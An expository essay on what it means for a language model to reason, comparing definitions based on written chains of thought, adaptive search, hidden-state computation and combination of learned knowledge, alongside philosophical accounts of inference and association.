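# Defining reasoning in language models by intermediate computation

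## What happens between a question and a model's answer

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text one small piece at a time. The people who build and study them often say that a model "reasoned" its way to an answer, but they don't agree on what the word means. Some researchers mean that the model wrote out its steps. Others use the word only for systems that follow rules, or that can handle problems unlike those in their training.

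Under one proposal, a model reasoned if its answer depended on nontrivial intermediate computation. This means that the network worked out an intermediate result between the question and the answer, and that a different intermediate result would have led to a different answer. The definition is meant to be operational, which means it specifies the observation or experiment that decides whether a model reasoned.

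A model that answers a question correctly may have worked out the answer or may have had it ready. In the Stanford lecture *LLM Reasoning*, Zhou (2025) asked for the last letters of the two words in "artificial intelligence", joined together, which gives "le". In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". Stevie Wonder sang it, and his mother's name was Lula.

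### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into these tokens. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a model that assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. In their illustration, the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33 after "So long and thanks for".

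A language model receives text as tokens, each represented by an index number that doesn't show which letters the token contains. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) gives the example of "strawberry", which reaches the model as "str", "raw" and "berry". The question about last letters is therefore harder for a model than for a person, who can see the letters on the page.

Inside the network, each index number becomes a vector, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. The 2025 draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) says that a transformer, the standard design for large language models, typically has 12 to 96 layers or more. Each layer computes a new vector for every token position by combining the position's current vector with vectors from earlier positions, using a mechanism called attention to weight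 the earlier vectors by relevance. The vectors at each layer are the model's hidden states.

After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state of the last position into a prediction. It multiplies this hidden state, *h*, by a matrix of learned numbers, *W*. The result, *Wh*, is a list of scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. One complete run, from input tokens to probabilities, is called a forward pass.

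Each forward pass yields one token. The program running the model picks the token, usually from among the most probable, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. If the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species*, one pass gives "Charles" and another gives "Darwin". The loop continues until the model produces a token that marks the end of the response.

Attention lets layer 21 use what layer 20 computed at the current position or any earlier one, but it never lets layer 1 do so. In a standard transformer, only the chosen token passes from the top layer back to the bottom. Anything else a layer computes is available only to the layers above it.

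### Four places where intermediate computation can sit

The simplest place for intermediate computation is the stack of layers in a single forward pass. Suppose a model must complete the "Superstition" prompt without writing anything first. After the network has processed the song's title, its lower layers might build a hidden state that represents Stevie Wonder, and its upper layers might use that state to find his mother. Each fact lookup is a hop. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, the result of the first hop that the second hop needs, and his name never appears in the output. Hidden reasoning is multi-step computation of this kind, carried out in hidden states instead of written text. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models carry out multi-step tasks, calls it implicit reasoning. The number of layers limits how many such steps fit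 in one pass.

A model can need several layers to work out even a single letter. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, trained small classifiers to recover a word's letters from the vectors inside four models of about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights). From the input vector alone, the classifiers found the first letter more than 80 percent of the time in three of the four models, and did steadily worse on later letters. From hidden states in the upper layers, they recovered letters at every tested position almost perfectly. In LLaMA3-8B, accuracy rose sharply a little under halfway through the layers. The models in this experiment were spelling words out from the beginning, which they do well; earlier studies found that models often fail when asked to name the letter at a given position. Producing a bare "le" would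 therefore take some computation inside the network, unless the network had stored the whole answer.

The second place for intermediate steps is the text the model writes. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed models a few worked examples and found that large models then wrote out their own intermediate steps, which they called a chain of thought, and solved more problems. In Zhou's version of the letters question, the model writes that "artificial" ends in "l", that "intelligence" ends in "e", and that joining them gives "le". Once the model has written the "l", it is an input token that layer 1 can use in every later pass. Likewise, in the song question, a model that first writes "The singer is Stevie Wonder" can use all its layers for the second hop. In 2022 this took special prompting, but developers now train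 models to produce such chains by default.

A model that reasons in writing must reduce each step to a choice of token. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed this constraint. Their method, Coconut, feeds the last hidden state back as the next input vector, where a standard model would pick a token and look up its vector. This produces a continuous chain of thought. They trained it by starting with ordinary written chains and replacing the steps with vectors in stages, beginning with the first step. A fed-back vector can hold several candidate next steps at once, whereas a written token commits the model to one. On a logic task that rewards planning ahead, a small GPT-2 model trained this way beat the same model trained on written chains.

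A person cannot read such a chain. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) says the vectors have "no inherent textual interpretation". This slightly understates what researchers can do, because Hao and colleagues could still apply the output step to a fed-back vector and see which tokens it made most likely. But that is an experiment on the network, which is different from reading a transcript.

The fourth place is in repeated passes through the layers. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, sends its hidden states through some of its layers several times before it emits a token. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes two examples in a September 2026 article. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, so each token passes through the equivalent of 44 layers. Ouro runs its 48 layers four times, the equivalent of 192. The second pass uses the same weights as the first but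 starts from hidden states that the first has already changed. For the "Superstition" question, a bridge entity that emerged only near the top of the stack on the first pass would be available to the lowest of the repeated layers on the second.

The number of loops need not be fixed in advance. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that can run more loops on demand, and so spend more computation on a problem without writing more text. Its developers call it a proof of concept. Raschka reports that scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, levelled off after about eight loops, while scores on school mathematics and programming problems kept rising.

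Looping may already be in wide use. The news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. OpenAI has not confirmed this, though Raschka thinks it is highly likely. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

Coconut and looping are easy to confuse because both keep the work in hidden states. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) distinguishes them by where the extra computation goes. Coconut adds positions to the sequence at every step, as a written chain of thought does, while looping adds depth at the existing positions and leaves the sequence the same length. Looping can also be combined with a written chain of thought, in which case the model does extra computation for every token it writes.

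### A stored answer and a computed answer

Suppose a model is asked to join the last letters of the words in "artificial intelligence" and replies only "le". Zhou labels a bare answer like this "no reasoning" because he defines reasoning as the tokens between input and output. The label describes the text and leaves open what happened in the layers. The network may have found the last letter of each word and put the two in order. Or it may have recalled "le" directly because the training data contained that pairing, which is plausible because Zhou's slides are public and print the question beside its answer. Replacing "artificial" with "synthetic" would distinguish the two possibilities, because the model could get the correct answer, "ce", by computing it but not by recalling the stored pairing.

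Even if a model writes out its steps, we can't tell whether it worked out the answer or recalled it. The same slides include the worked solution, so the model could reproduce the steps from memory as easily as the answer.

Wei and colleagues asked models to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" should give "yn". They built the names at random from lists of common first and last names, so the models were unlikely to be recalling whole answers. The worked examples all used two-word names. When the test names had three or four words, models that answered directly failed. Models that wrote out their steps kept part of their accuracy, and the larger models kept more. The models are long out of date, but the design still makes sense because a procedure can be applied to longer names that a list of answers wouldn't cover. The paper leaves open whether the network was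 actually reasoning.

For the song, the computed route has the form mother(singer(Superstition)), where the model finds the value of the inner expression and then applies the outer one to it. The stored route treats the whole description as a single entry. The song and the name Lula appeared close together in the training text, and the network learned a direct association between them that bypasses Stevie Wonder. Yang and colleagues point out that if engineers edit the model's record of who Stevie Wonder's mother is, a computed answer to the two-hop question changes with it, while a stored answer stays the same.

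A model's answer may be partly stored and partly computed, since Yang and colleagues expect a prediction to draw on several pathways at once, from shallow word association to multi-hop inference. Each step of the computed route also retrieves something that training stored in the weights, but the route uses the first result to select the second. For example, to name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a model following this route retrieves the fact that Stevie Wonder sang it, then uses his identity to retrieve his mother's name.

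A model can fail to combine two facts even when its weights hold both. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on chains of facts from Wikidata, with written reasoning switched off. It counted a chain only if the model had answered each of its facts correctly as a separate question. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron still got only 37 to 64 percent of the two-hop questions right. When the prompt supplied the facts, under invented names so that memory could not help, all three got every two-hop question right.

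The correct answers in that experiment are harder to interpret than the wrong ones. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata directly links the first entity to the last, which excludes many questions a model could answer without combining facts. But a sentence elsewhere in the training data could still connect those two entities. So the correct answers behind a model's 64 percent score might be computed, stored or a mixture of the two.

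How a model reaches its answers affects what people can conclude from its behaviour. The meaning of a test score depends on whether the model worked out the answers or had seen them before. Pan and colleagues cite a study in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three once the questions no longer allowed shortcuts. Recalling stored answers also gives no reason to expect that a model will solve a problem nobody has posed before. And anyone who reads a chain of thought to learn what a model is doing needs to know whether the answer depended on that text or on hidden states that the text leaves out.

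Anyone judging a claim that a model reasoned therefore faces three questions. What must be true of the computation between question and answer for it to count as reasoning? Which measurements or experiments would show that this was true in a given case? And since each step of the computation may itself retrieve a learned pattern, does any definition separate reasoning from retrieval?

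## Definitions by what the system does between input and answer

A process definition specifies what a system must do between question and answer for the answer to count as reasoned, whether or not the answer is correct. Researchers have proposed at least four such definitions that apply to learned systems, and they would classify some answers differently.

### Steps written before the answer

The simplest process definition depends only on the text the model writes. In the Stanford lecture, Zhou drew "intermediate steps / tokens" between an input and an output, and labelled them reasoning. Raschka (2025), in *First Look at Reasoning From Scratch*, the opening chapter of a textbook, defined reasoning as "the model's ability to produce intermediate steps before providing a final answer". Manning's *Understanding reasoning models*, the publisher's summary of that chapter in the finished book,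 adds that the steps may be visible to the user or hidden inside tags. The model still writes hidden steps as tokens that its developer can read, but the product doesn't display them.

The idea grew out of a practical problem with arithmetic. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) pointed out that a model that answers in one forward pass uses the same number of layers for a hard problem as for an easy one. They let the model write "an arbitrary sequence of intermediate tokens", which they called a scratchpad, before its answer. For 29 plus 57, the training text worked through the columns: 9 plus 7 gives 6, carry 1, and 2 plus 5 plus 1 gives 8. The training sums had at most eight digits. On sums with nine or ten digits, models trained without the scratchpad failed completely, while models trained with it did better the larger they were.

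The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces chain-of-thought prompting back to this scratchpad. Wei and colleagues used worked examples in the prompt instead of special training. To test whether the order mattered, they had models give the answer before the steps. Accuracy was then about the same as with no steps, so the benefit came from writing the steps before the answer.

Under this definition, reasoning is a property of a particular response, not of a model, because the same model can reason in one response to a question and not in another. In an example from Zhou's slides, a model is asked how many apples someone and their father have in total if the person has 3 and the father has 2 more than that. The model's most probable response was "5 apples", with no steps. In some less probable responses, it worked out that the father has 5 apples, added the 3 and got 8.

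The definition also counts any response with intermediate steps as reasoning, even when the steps are bad or useless. Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical chains and scored lower than when they answered directly. They also read 50 chains in which a larger model had reached the right answer, and found two that got there by coincidence. In one experiment by Nye and colleagues, written steps lowered accuracy. With only 374 programming tasks to learn from, models that traced a program line by line predicted its output correctly 5 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for models that answered directly.

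What the definition leaves out is hidden reasoning, which is why the bare answer "le" counts as unreasoned whatever happened in the layers.

The obvious objection is that a transcript proves the model wrote the steps, but not that they contributed to the answer. One reply, drawn from Zhou's slides, is that intermediate tokens let a network of fixed size solve problems that would otherwise need a far deeper one. That is a good reason to expect written steps to matter in general, and in Wei and colleagues' experiments the gain disappeared when dots replaced the steps. But this evidence doesn't establish that any particular chain contributed to its answer. The definition's main advantage is that anyone with the full transcript can apply it. Raschka and the publisher claim little more, since the summary calls it an engineering description and not a philosophical claim about machine minds.

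### Search that chooses its next step and its stopping point

In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) set a stricter requirement for the steps. They define reasoning as a search that starts from the concepts in the input and links them, through intermediate concepts, to the concepts in the output. They take this idea of search from John Locke, who wrote that when the mind can't compare two ideas directly, it has to look for other ideas that link them.

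They then put the definition into symbols. The system applies a function to the input *x* and gets a first state, *s*₁ = *f*₁(*x*). Every later state comes from the one before it:

*s*ₜ = *f*ₜ(*s*ₜ₋₁)

A state holds whatever the system has established so far. The system chooses each step's function, *f*ₜ, based on the previous state, *s*ₜ₋₁. After each step it applies a halting predicate, *H*(*x*, *s*ₜ), which is a yes-or-no test of whether it has reached the goal. The process ends at the first step *k* for which *H*(*x*, *s*ₖ) = 1. Both the choice of the next step and the stopping time must depend on the intermediate states, so taking several steps is not enough.

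A number game meets both conditions. The player starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until reaching 1. Starting from 8 takes three steps (4, 2, 1), and starting from 6 takes eight (3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1). The route and its length depend on the number reached at each step, so they can't be known from the rules alone. By contrast, "double it, add three, halve the result" always takes three steps in the same order, so it is not a search. The game also shows that the definition in words differs from the definition in symbols, since a player who follows the rules isn't looking for a connection between concepts.

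For language models, the main consequence is that a single forward pass can't qualify as reasoning, because it has a fixed number of layers and can't keep going until some condition is met. Theorems about circuit depth make this limit precise. Nwadike and colleagues also rule out written chains restricted to a set number of steps, such as exactly three or five. An ordinary chain of thought can qualify, because the model can keep writing until the condition is met. Nwadike and colleagues accept that reasoning could in principle happen internally, and compare a system that can't show its steps to Stephen Hawking, whose loss of speech did not reduce his ability to reason. But they want researchers to evaluate written traces, partly because outsiders can't access the hidden states of many leading models.

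Answers that don't come from search fall into two other categories, memorization and comprehension. Memorization is the ability to "reproduce or retrieve a previously observed token sequence with near token-exact fidelity", and it typically fails when the wording changes more than slightly. One example asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, which a person who had never seen the term "appeal to ignorance" could not work out. Comprehension covers learned associations that still work when the question is paraphrased but need no step-by-step search. One example is a multiple-choice question about Sammy, who "wanted to go to where the people were". Associating "people" with "populated areas" is enough to pick the right option.

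Wei and colleagues had used the same question about Sammy, with a written chain that rules out the race track, the desert and the other options. Under Zhou's definition, a model that produced this chain would be reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues would say that the question needs only comprehension. The earlier results give them some support, because chain-of-thought prompting brought almost no gain on the test that the question comes from.

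The boundary between comprehension and reasoning is less clear elsewhere. As an example of reasoning, Nwadike and colleagues give a question about a study of an education programme for young children, in which the reader must spot what is wrong with extending the result to all children. Their example of comprehension is a question about a patient who dismisses pharmacists' objections because pharmacists have money at stake, in which the reader must say how the patient's argument works. Both questions require analysing a short argument. Nwadike and colleagues sorted them by reading them, without measuring how many steps any model took. By their own account, the sorting should also depend on what the model has seen before. Someone who has seen three school maths problems may have to search for the solution to the fourth, but someone who has seen ten thousand may only need to recognise a familiar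 pattern.

### Does a two-step syllogism count?

All sparrows are birds, all birds are animals, and all animals are mortal, so all sparrows are mortal. The derivation takes two steps. The first two premises give "all sparrows are animals", and adding the third gives the conclusion.

Suppose a system always combines the first two premises, combines the result with the third, and stops. Its conclusion depends on the intermediate result, and it would work just as well with invented words, for which it has no associations. Yet it fails the test in symbols, because neither the order nor the number of its steps depends on the intermediate results. It also isn't memorizing, and "comprehension" is a poor name for a derivation about words the system has never seen, so it doesn't fit naturally into any of the three categories.

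This is awkward for Nwadike and colleagues, because the tradition they appeal to counts such derivations as reasoning. Their table of historical precedents lists Aristotle's "syllogistic derivation from premises" under reasoning. It also cites a modern philosophical dictionary that defines reasoning as passing from premises to a conclusion, with no condition on the number of steps. Their definition in words, a chain of intermediate concepts that continues until it makes the connection, also fits the sparrow example.

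They could reply that the procedure behind the two steps matters. A system meets the halting condition if it can handle chains of any length and stops after two steps because it has connected sparrows with mortality. To distinguish it from a system that always takes two steps, a researcher would give both systems chains of five or nine premises and see which one continues past two steps.

In that form, the definition still counts most ordinary syllogisms as reasoning, but whether the system reasoned about sparrows now depends on what it would have done with a longer argument, so the evidence from a single case can no longer settle that case. The definition also still excludes the rigid system, although that system derived its conclusion. Adaptive search is better understood as a more demanding ability than reasoning in general. It is the ability that matters for problems whose length nobody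 knows in advance, such as finding a proof, and a test for it provides little evidence about short derivations.

### Hidden states, written text or sheer computation

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, starts from a different disagreement. Extra intermediate computation often improves a model's answers, but researchers disagree about which part of it is responsible. Wang separates three hypotheses, which attribute the improvement to the content of the written chain, to the path of hidden states that carries the model's "intermediate commitments", or to the amount of serial computation, whatever its form.

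Under the hidden-state hypothesis (H1 in the paper), multi-step reasoning is "primarily mediated by latent-state trajectories", and the written chain of thought is at best a partial report of them. Under the written-text hypothesis (H2), it is "primarily mediated by explicit surface CoT", and hidden states matter because they produce the text. Under the compute hypothesis (H0), neither has a special role, and a model does better because it has computed for longer, with the form of that computation hardly mattering.

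The hypotheses predict different results when a researcher changes the text, the hidden states, or the amount of computation and holds the other two fixed. If the text carries the reasoning, changing a relevant written step should change the answer, and the same amount of irrelevant text should not help as much. If hidden states carry it, changing them should change the answer even when the text is missing or misleading, and the model should often settle on an answer before the text states it. If the compute hypothesis is right, adding the same amount of computation in any form should recover most of the gain.

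Wang finds some support for all three in earlier work. The best evidence for written text comes from systems in which a separate program executes the written steps, so the answer has to depend on them. The compute hypothesis is supported by studies in which drawing more samples or searching more deeply raised accuracy, and by experiments in which filler tokens preserved part of the benefit of a written chain. For hidden states, Wang cites studies in which classifiers recovered correct facts from inside a model whose output was biased, or predicted whether an answer would be right before the model had finished writing it. In other studies, researchers improved accuracy without any chain of thought by adjusting a few internal features. Wang treats the classifier results as only suggestive and concedes that many of the adjustment studies did not hold the amount of computation constant.

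To make up for this, Wang compared the best available method of each kind, with matched computation, on three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected set of school maths problems, methods that act on hidden states beat the runner-up by 1.9 percentage points. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions where Wang required a written search plan for success, methods based on written text led by 2.3 points. On harder problems from the MATH collection, where the set-up included search and a program to check candidate answers, methods based on extra computation led by 3.4 points. No kind of method clearly led on a programming test.

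A method can raise accuracy without revealing how the model normally works, so Wang also intervened on the hidden states directly. On GSM8K-Platinum, removing a hidden-state signal that predicted success lowered accuracy by 8.6 points more than a comparable sham intervention did. Inserting the correct signal into failing attempts rescued 6.3 points more than a random insertion did. Models also did 4.9 points better with the signal intact and the text corrupted than with the text intact and the signal removed. On HotpotQA, they did 1.9 points better with the text intact and the signal removed.

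These interventions are the strongest part of the case, and they also keep the definition from being circular. Wang describes the relevant hidden states as those that carry commitments "during reasoning", so the definition needs another way to identify them. The tests provide one by requiring that the signal appear before the decisive written step, that removing it do harm, and that inserting it help.

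Wang's conclusion in favour of hidden states is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Wang offers it as a default for "ordinary" tasks, meaning those that don't require written steps or depend mainly on search, which excludes the conditions in which the other two hypotheses do best. The margins are small, and the result depends on the set-up as much as the subject, since GSM8K-Platinum and MATH are both collections of maths problems but have different winners.

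In a transformer, a written step can influence later tokens only through the hidden states the network computes from it. If removing a hidden state ruins the answer, the lost information may therefore have come from the text. Wang's timing measurements partly address this difficulty. In Qwen3-8B, one of the models tested, the signal on GSM8K-Platinum scored 0.69 at the end of the prompt and 0.84 just before the answer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. Part of the signal was there before the model had written anything, so the text can't account for all of it. But the measurements don't show how much the text contributed to the increase. They support examining hidden states first as a working rule, more than a claim about where reasoning always takes place.

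### Combining what a system has already learned

Before chains of thought were introduced, Bottou (2011) suggested in *From Machine Learning to Machine Reasoning* that reasoning is "algebraically manipulating previously acquired knowledge in order to answer a new question". "Algebraically" means that there are rules for combining pieces of knowledge, which for Bottou are trained modules, just as there are rules for combining terms in an equation.

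One example is a face recognizer. Engineers have few photographs labelled with names, but they can easily collect pairs of faces that probably show the same person or two different people. Two faces in one picture, for instance, usually belong to different people. The engineers use these pairs to train two modules together, one that turns a face into a compact description and one that compares two descriptions. They then connect the first module to a new module that outputs names, and they can train the new one on far fewer labelled photographs. The resulting system uses what the first module learned from comparing faces to name them, which the original system couldn't do.

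The definition is deliberately broad. It covers logical inference, probability calculations, and a text scanner that chains together a character separator, a character recognizer and a language model. Bottou also lists astrology as a reasoning system, though one unlikely to predict anything useful. The definition excludes a system that only returns stored answers to questions it has met before.

Bottou treats plain concatenation as a rudimentary form of reasoning and argues that richer rules of combination lead by degrees to higher forms. One such rule merges two vectors into a single vector of the same kind, so a system can apply it again to its own output. Five applications reduce the six words of "the cat sat on the mat" to one vector, and a longer sentence takes more. On this view, reasoning is a matter of degree. That is a fair answer to critics who find a definition that admits a text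 scanner too weak to be interesting, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a particular system has done enough.

In the face example, engineers do the combining long before anyone asks a question. For a language model itself to reason under Bottou's proposal, it would have to combine what it knows while answering. Identifying Stevie Wonder's mother by the computed route fits well, since it combines two learned facts. But the question must also be new, and Bottou doesn't say how different it must be from earlier ones.

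### Where the four proposals disagree

All four definitions describe computation that happens between input and answer and is supposed to produce the answer. They differ on where this computation takes place and how flexible it has to be. The difference shows when a model follows that computed route entirely within its layers and prints only "Lula".

| Proposal | Where the computation sits | How flexible it must be | Is the unwritten "Lula" reasoned? |
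|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Raschka | In written tokens | No requirement | No |
| Nwadike and colleagues | In a series of states, preferably written | Next step and stopping time depend on the states | No, because one pass has a fixed depth |
| Wang | In hidden states, unless the task forces it into text | No requirement | Yes, if changing the hidden states changes the answer |
| Bottou | In the combination of learned parts | The combination must answer a new question | Yes, if the question is new |

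Two people could agree on every fact about this network and still disagree about whether it reasoned. Zhou's definition excludes it because of where the intermediate step occurs, but would count it as reasoning if the model wrote "The singer is Stevie Wonder" before answering. Nwadike and colleagues exclude it because it isn't flexible enough. Writing out the bridge entity would change that only if the model could also continue through longer chains and stop at the right place.

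The proposals also differ in whether they guarantee that the answer depended on the intermediate result. In the equations of Nwadike and colleagues it must, because each state is computed from the last, and the same is true of Bottou's connected modules. Wang tests for dependence by experiment. Zhou and Raschka don't require it, so their definition includes a chain of thought that the model wrote and then ignored. A definition based only on dependence would exclude that chain and include both the unwritten "Lula" and the rigid two-step syllogism. How well the same procedure handles longer problems would then be measured separately.

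## Definitions by rules, reasons and the ability to handle new problems

Someone who believes that it rained last night may conclude that the streets are wet. Philosophers treat this as a standard case of inference, even though the person reaches the conclusion in one step. They are interested more in how the premises relate to the conclusion than in what happens between them. Other researchers define reasoning by logical consistency or by the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. None of these definitions mentions intermediate steps, so they can include cases that a definition based on intermediate computation excludes, and exclude cases that it includes.

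### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

One thought can cause another without any inference. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, describes a depressive who thinks "I am having so much fun" and then always thinks of the suffering in the world. The content of the thoughts matters, but the person doesn't treat the fun as a reason to believe that there is suffering.

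Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, proposed the Taking Condition to exclude such cases. It requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion, and to draw the conclusion "because of that fact". Smithies's *Inference Without the Taking Condition* quotes this wording and then argues against the condition. The wording makes the condition partly causal. If the thinker had not taken rain as a reason to expect wet streets, the rain would not have led to the conclusion in the same way.

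In the 2018 paper, Boghossian connects the condition to responsibility. When people infer, they make the premises their reason for the conclusion. That reason can be good or bad, and others can hold them responsible for reasoning well or badly. Responsibility requires control, so although digestion can also go well or badly, nobody blames a person directly for digesting badly. He therefore counts machine inferences as "out", because we hold at most the designers, builders or users responsible.

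Limiting inference to reasoning that someone can be held responsible for quickly excludes machines, without any evidence about how they work. Boghossian stipulates that he is interested in this kind of inference because it matters to the theory of knowledge, and he allows that a simpler notion may account for what people call inference in machines. The stipulation isn't much help in judging a claim about a language model, because no experiment on a network could show whether people ought to hold it responsible.

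The condition is also disputed for people, because most everyday inferences are quick and involve no explicit thought about what supports what. Boghossian replies that the taking is tacit, like the rules for operating a phone, which people learn explicitly and later follow without thinking about them. The condition also threatens a regress. If taking is a general belief that premises of one kind support conclusions of another, then applying it to a particular case looks like a further inference, which would need its own taking. Boghossian answers that general states can guide behaviour directly. For example, a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand whenever the ball comes to the left can do so without inferring anything.

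In a comment on the original paper, Wright (2012) objects that people also infer from suppositions, and even from claims they think are false, to see what would follow. A person can therefore infer a conclusion without believing it. Smithies argues that the condition can't explain all the knowledge that people ordinarily think they gain by inference.

The rain inference meets Boghossian's condition without any intermediate conclusion, although the thinker must draw the conclusion because they take the premises to support it. An adding machine that carries digits from column to column computes intermediate results that its answer depends on, but like every other machine, it fails the condition.

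### Built-in rules and judgments of similarity

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018), in *Inferential Transitions*, leave responsibility aside and look for a kind of inference that psychologists can study. They argue that much of it is fast and unconscious. In an experiment they cite, people read a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds, and then p flashed for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for them to notice. This made q easier to process, but flashing q had no comparable effect on p. A simple association between p and q would tend to work in both directions, so the result suggests that people were following a rule.

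They call the basic phenomenon a bare inferential transition. A transition from mental state A to mental state B qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. A and B are discursive, meaning that they have parts that combine in a definite way, as the words of a sentence do and the regions of a picture don't.
2. The system's architecture contains a rule, and A fits the "if" part of the rule and B the "then" part because of how A and B are put together.
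3. No intervening factor is responsible for the transition.

One of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's rules is "If X is an AN, then X is an N", where A is an adjective and N is a noun. The thought "Bertha is a brown cow" fits the "if" part, with "brown" as A and "cow" as N, so the system produces "Bertha is a cow". The rule depends only on structure, so it works the same way for red cars. It would also wrongly turn "Bertha is a fake cow" into "Bertha is a cow". But they require only that inference follow some logic, whether or not that logic is a good one.

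A routine that always moved from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" would not qualify, because its rule applies only to rain and streets. To infer that the streets are wet, the system must also hold the thought "if it is raining, the streets are wet". It then combines the two thoughts by modus ponens, a general rule that applies to any subject.

Whether a system contains a rule depends on what it would do if nothing interfered. A mind could contain modus ponens and still break it often, for example through lapses of memory, while another could reach the right conclusions by association without containing the rule. Counting right answers therefore can't show whether a system contains the rule. A transition that starts as an inference can also become an association. Someone who has often inferred that apples are coloured from the fact that they are red may end up with an association that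 still feels like an inference. The original inference is like a computed answer in a language model, and the later association is like a stored one.

The thought about Bertha qualifies although it takes a single step. A network could also get from "Superstition" to Stevie Wonder and then to Lula by two associations. Its answer would depend on the bridge entity, Stevie Wonder, so the network would pass a test of intermediate computation, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would not call the process inference.

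The philosopher Cameron Buckner rejects the sharp line between inference and association. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) describes his view that inference is a refined form of association, in which one judges a situation to be similar to others. Buckner's example is a population of lions in the Selous Game Reserve. Lions usually leave giraffes alone because a giraffe's kick is dangerous, but these lions have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. A lioness who sees a giraffe there recognises the kind of situation and acts on it without using a formal rule.

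This is probably the easiest of the three accounts for a language model to satisfy. A single comparison with past cases could be enough, so the account doesn't require a chain of intermediate results. Much of what Nwadike and colleagues called comprehension would also count as inference under this account. The adding machine again fails to qualify, because it carries digits without judging any two things to be similar.

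### Do language models only associate?

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, argue that ChatGPT doesn't think because thinkers are by nature rational and ChatGPT, if it thinks, is not. Their reason for the second premise is that ChatGPT doesn't respond correctly to its evidence. According to Gottlieb and colleagues, the worry behind this premise is that any evidence the model had would concern patterns among words. For example, how often "Paris" follows "the capital of France is" would be a fact about English text, and Stoljar and Zhang deny that such facts support conclusions about the world.

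Gottlieb and colleagues reject the premise that thinkers must be rational. A maths teacher who finds a bad inference in a student's work still counts it as an inference. Likewise, a system that usually inferred badly would still be inferring, and therefore thinking. But they doubt that language models infer at all, and hold that any thinking that models do is probably only association.

By their test, a transition is associative if conditioning can change it directly and reasons can't. Suppose someone eats lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, vomits, and from then on feels sick at the smell. Learning that the fish was poisoned, and that lutefisk itself is harmless, won't remove the nausea. Extinction can, by repeatedly presenting the smell without the sickness until the link weakens, and so can counterconditioning, which attaches an opposite value to the smell. Reasons can change an inference, however.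 In an example from Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, a person stops inferring that a banana is yellow after finding out that bananas are really red and that earlier experience of yellow ones was an elaborate prank.

Gottlieb and colleagues then go through the ways of changing a language model's behaviour:

- **Further training on text** counts as extinction. A toy model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" predicts "furiously" after "sleep". After enough training on Wikipedia, where that pairing is rare, it predicts something like "peacefully".
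- **Fine-tuning on human ratings** counts as counterconditioning, because low scores attach a negative value to replies such as "that's a stupid question".
- **Changing a setting such as temperature**, which controls how often the program picks less probable tokens, doesn't target any particular transition. They compare it to an electrode in the brain, which could disrupt inferences and associations alike.
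- **Chatting** is the hard case, because a user can give the model what look like reasons.

A model can also learn a pattern from examples in a prompt. Given that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, it answers that 4 goes with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this doesn't look much like associative learning, but they deny that chatting is a rational intervention, because the model's weights stay fixed during a conversation. They argue that a thinker must believe a reason to act on it, and that a model's beliefs, if it had any, would be stored in its weights. So when a user writes "Baltimore is not in Texas", that can't become the model's own reason for giving up the claim that Baltimore is the capital of Texas.

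Fixed weights don't seem enough to show that a model lacks beliefs. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count momentary judgements as thoughts, as well as standing beliefs. A correction in the prompt affects the hidden states at later positions, and those states could store a judgement for as long as the conversation lasts. Similarly, a person with severe amnesia who can't form lasting memories can still change their mind on hearing a good argument.

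If reasoning means following rules, we should also expect the weights to stay fixed. In Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's explanation of why inference responds to reasons, the rule stays the same while the premises change. Suppose someone believes that an object has property G, then learns that it has property F and that nothing with F has G. They use modus ponens, as before, to conclude that the object lacks G. A network with fixed weights could work the same way when its prompt changes. This doesn't prove that it does, but fixed weights are not evidence against it.

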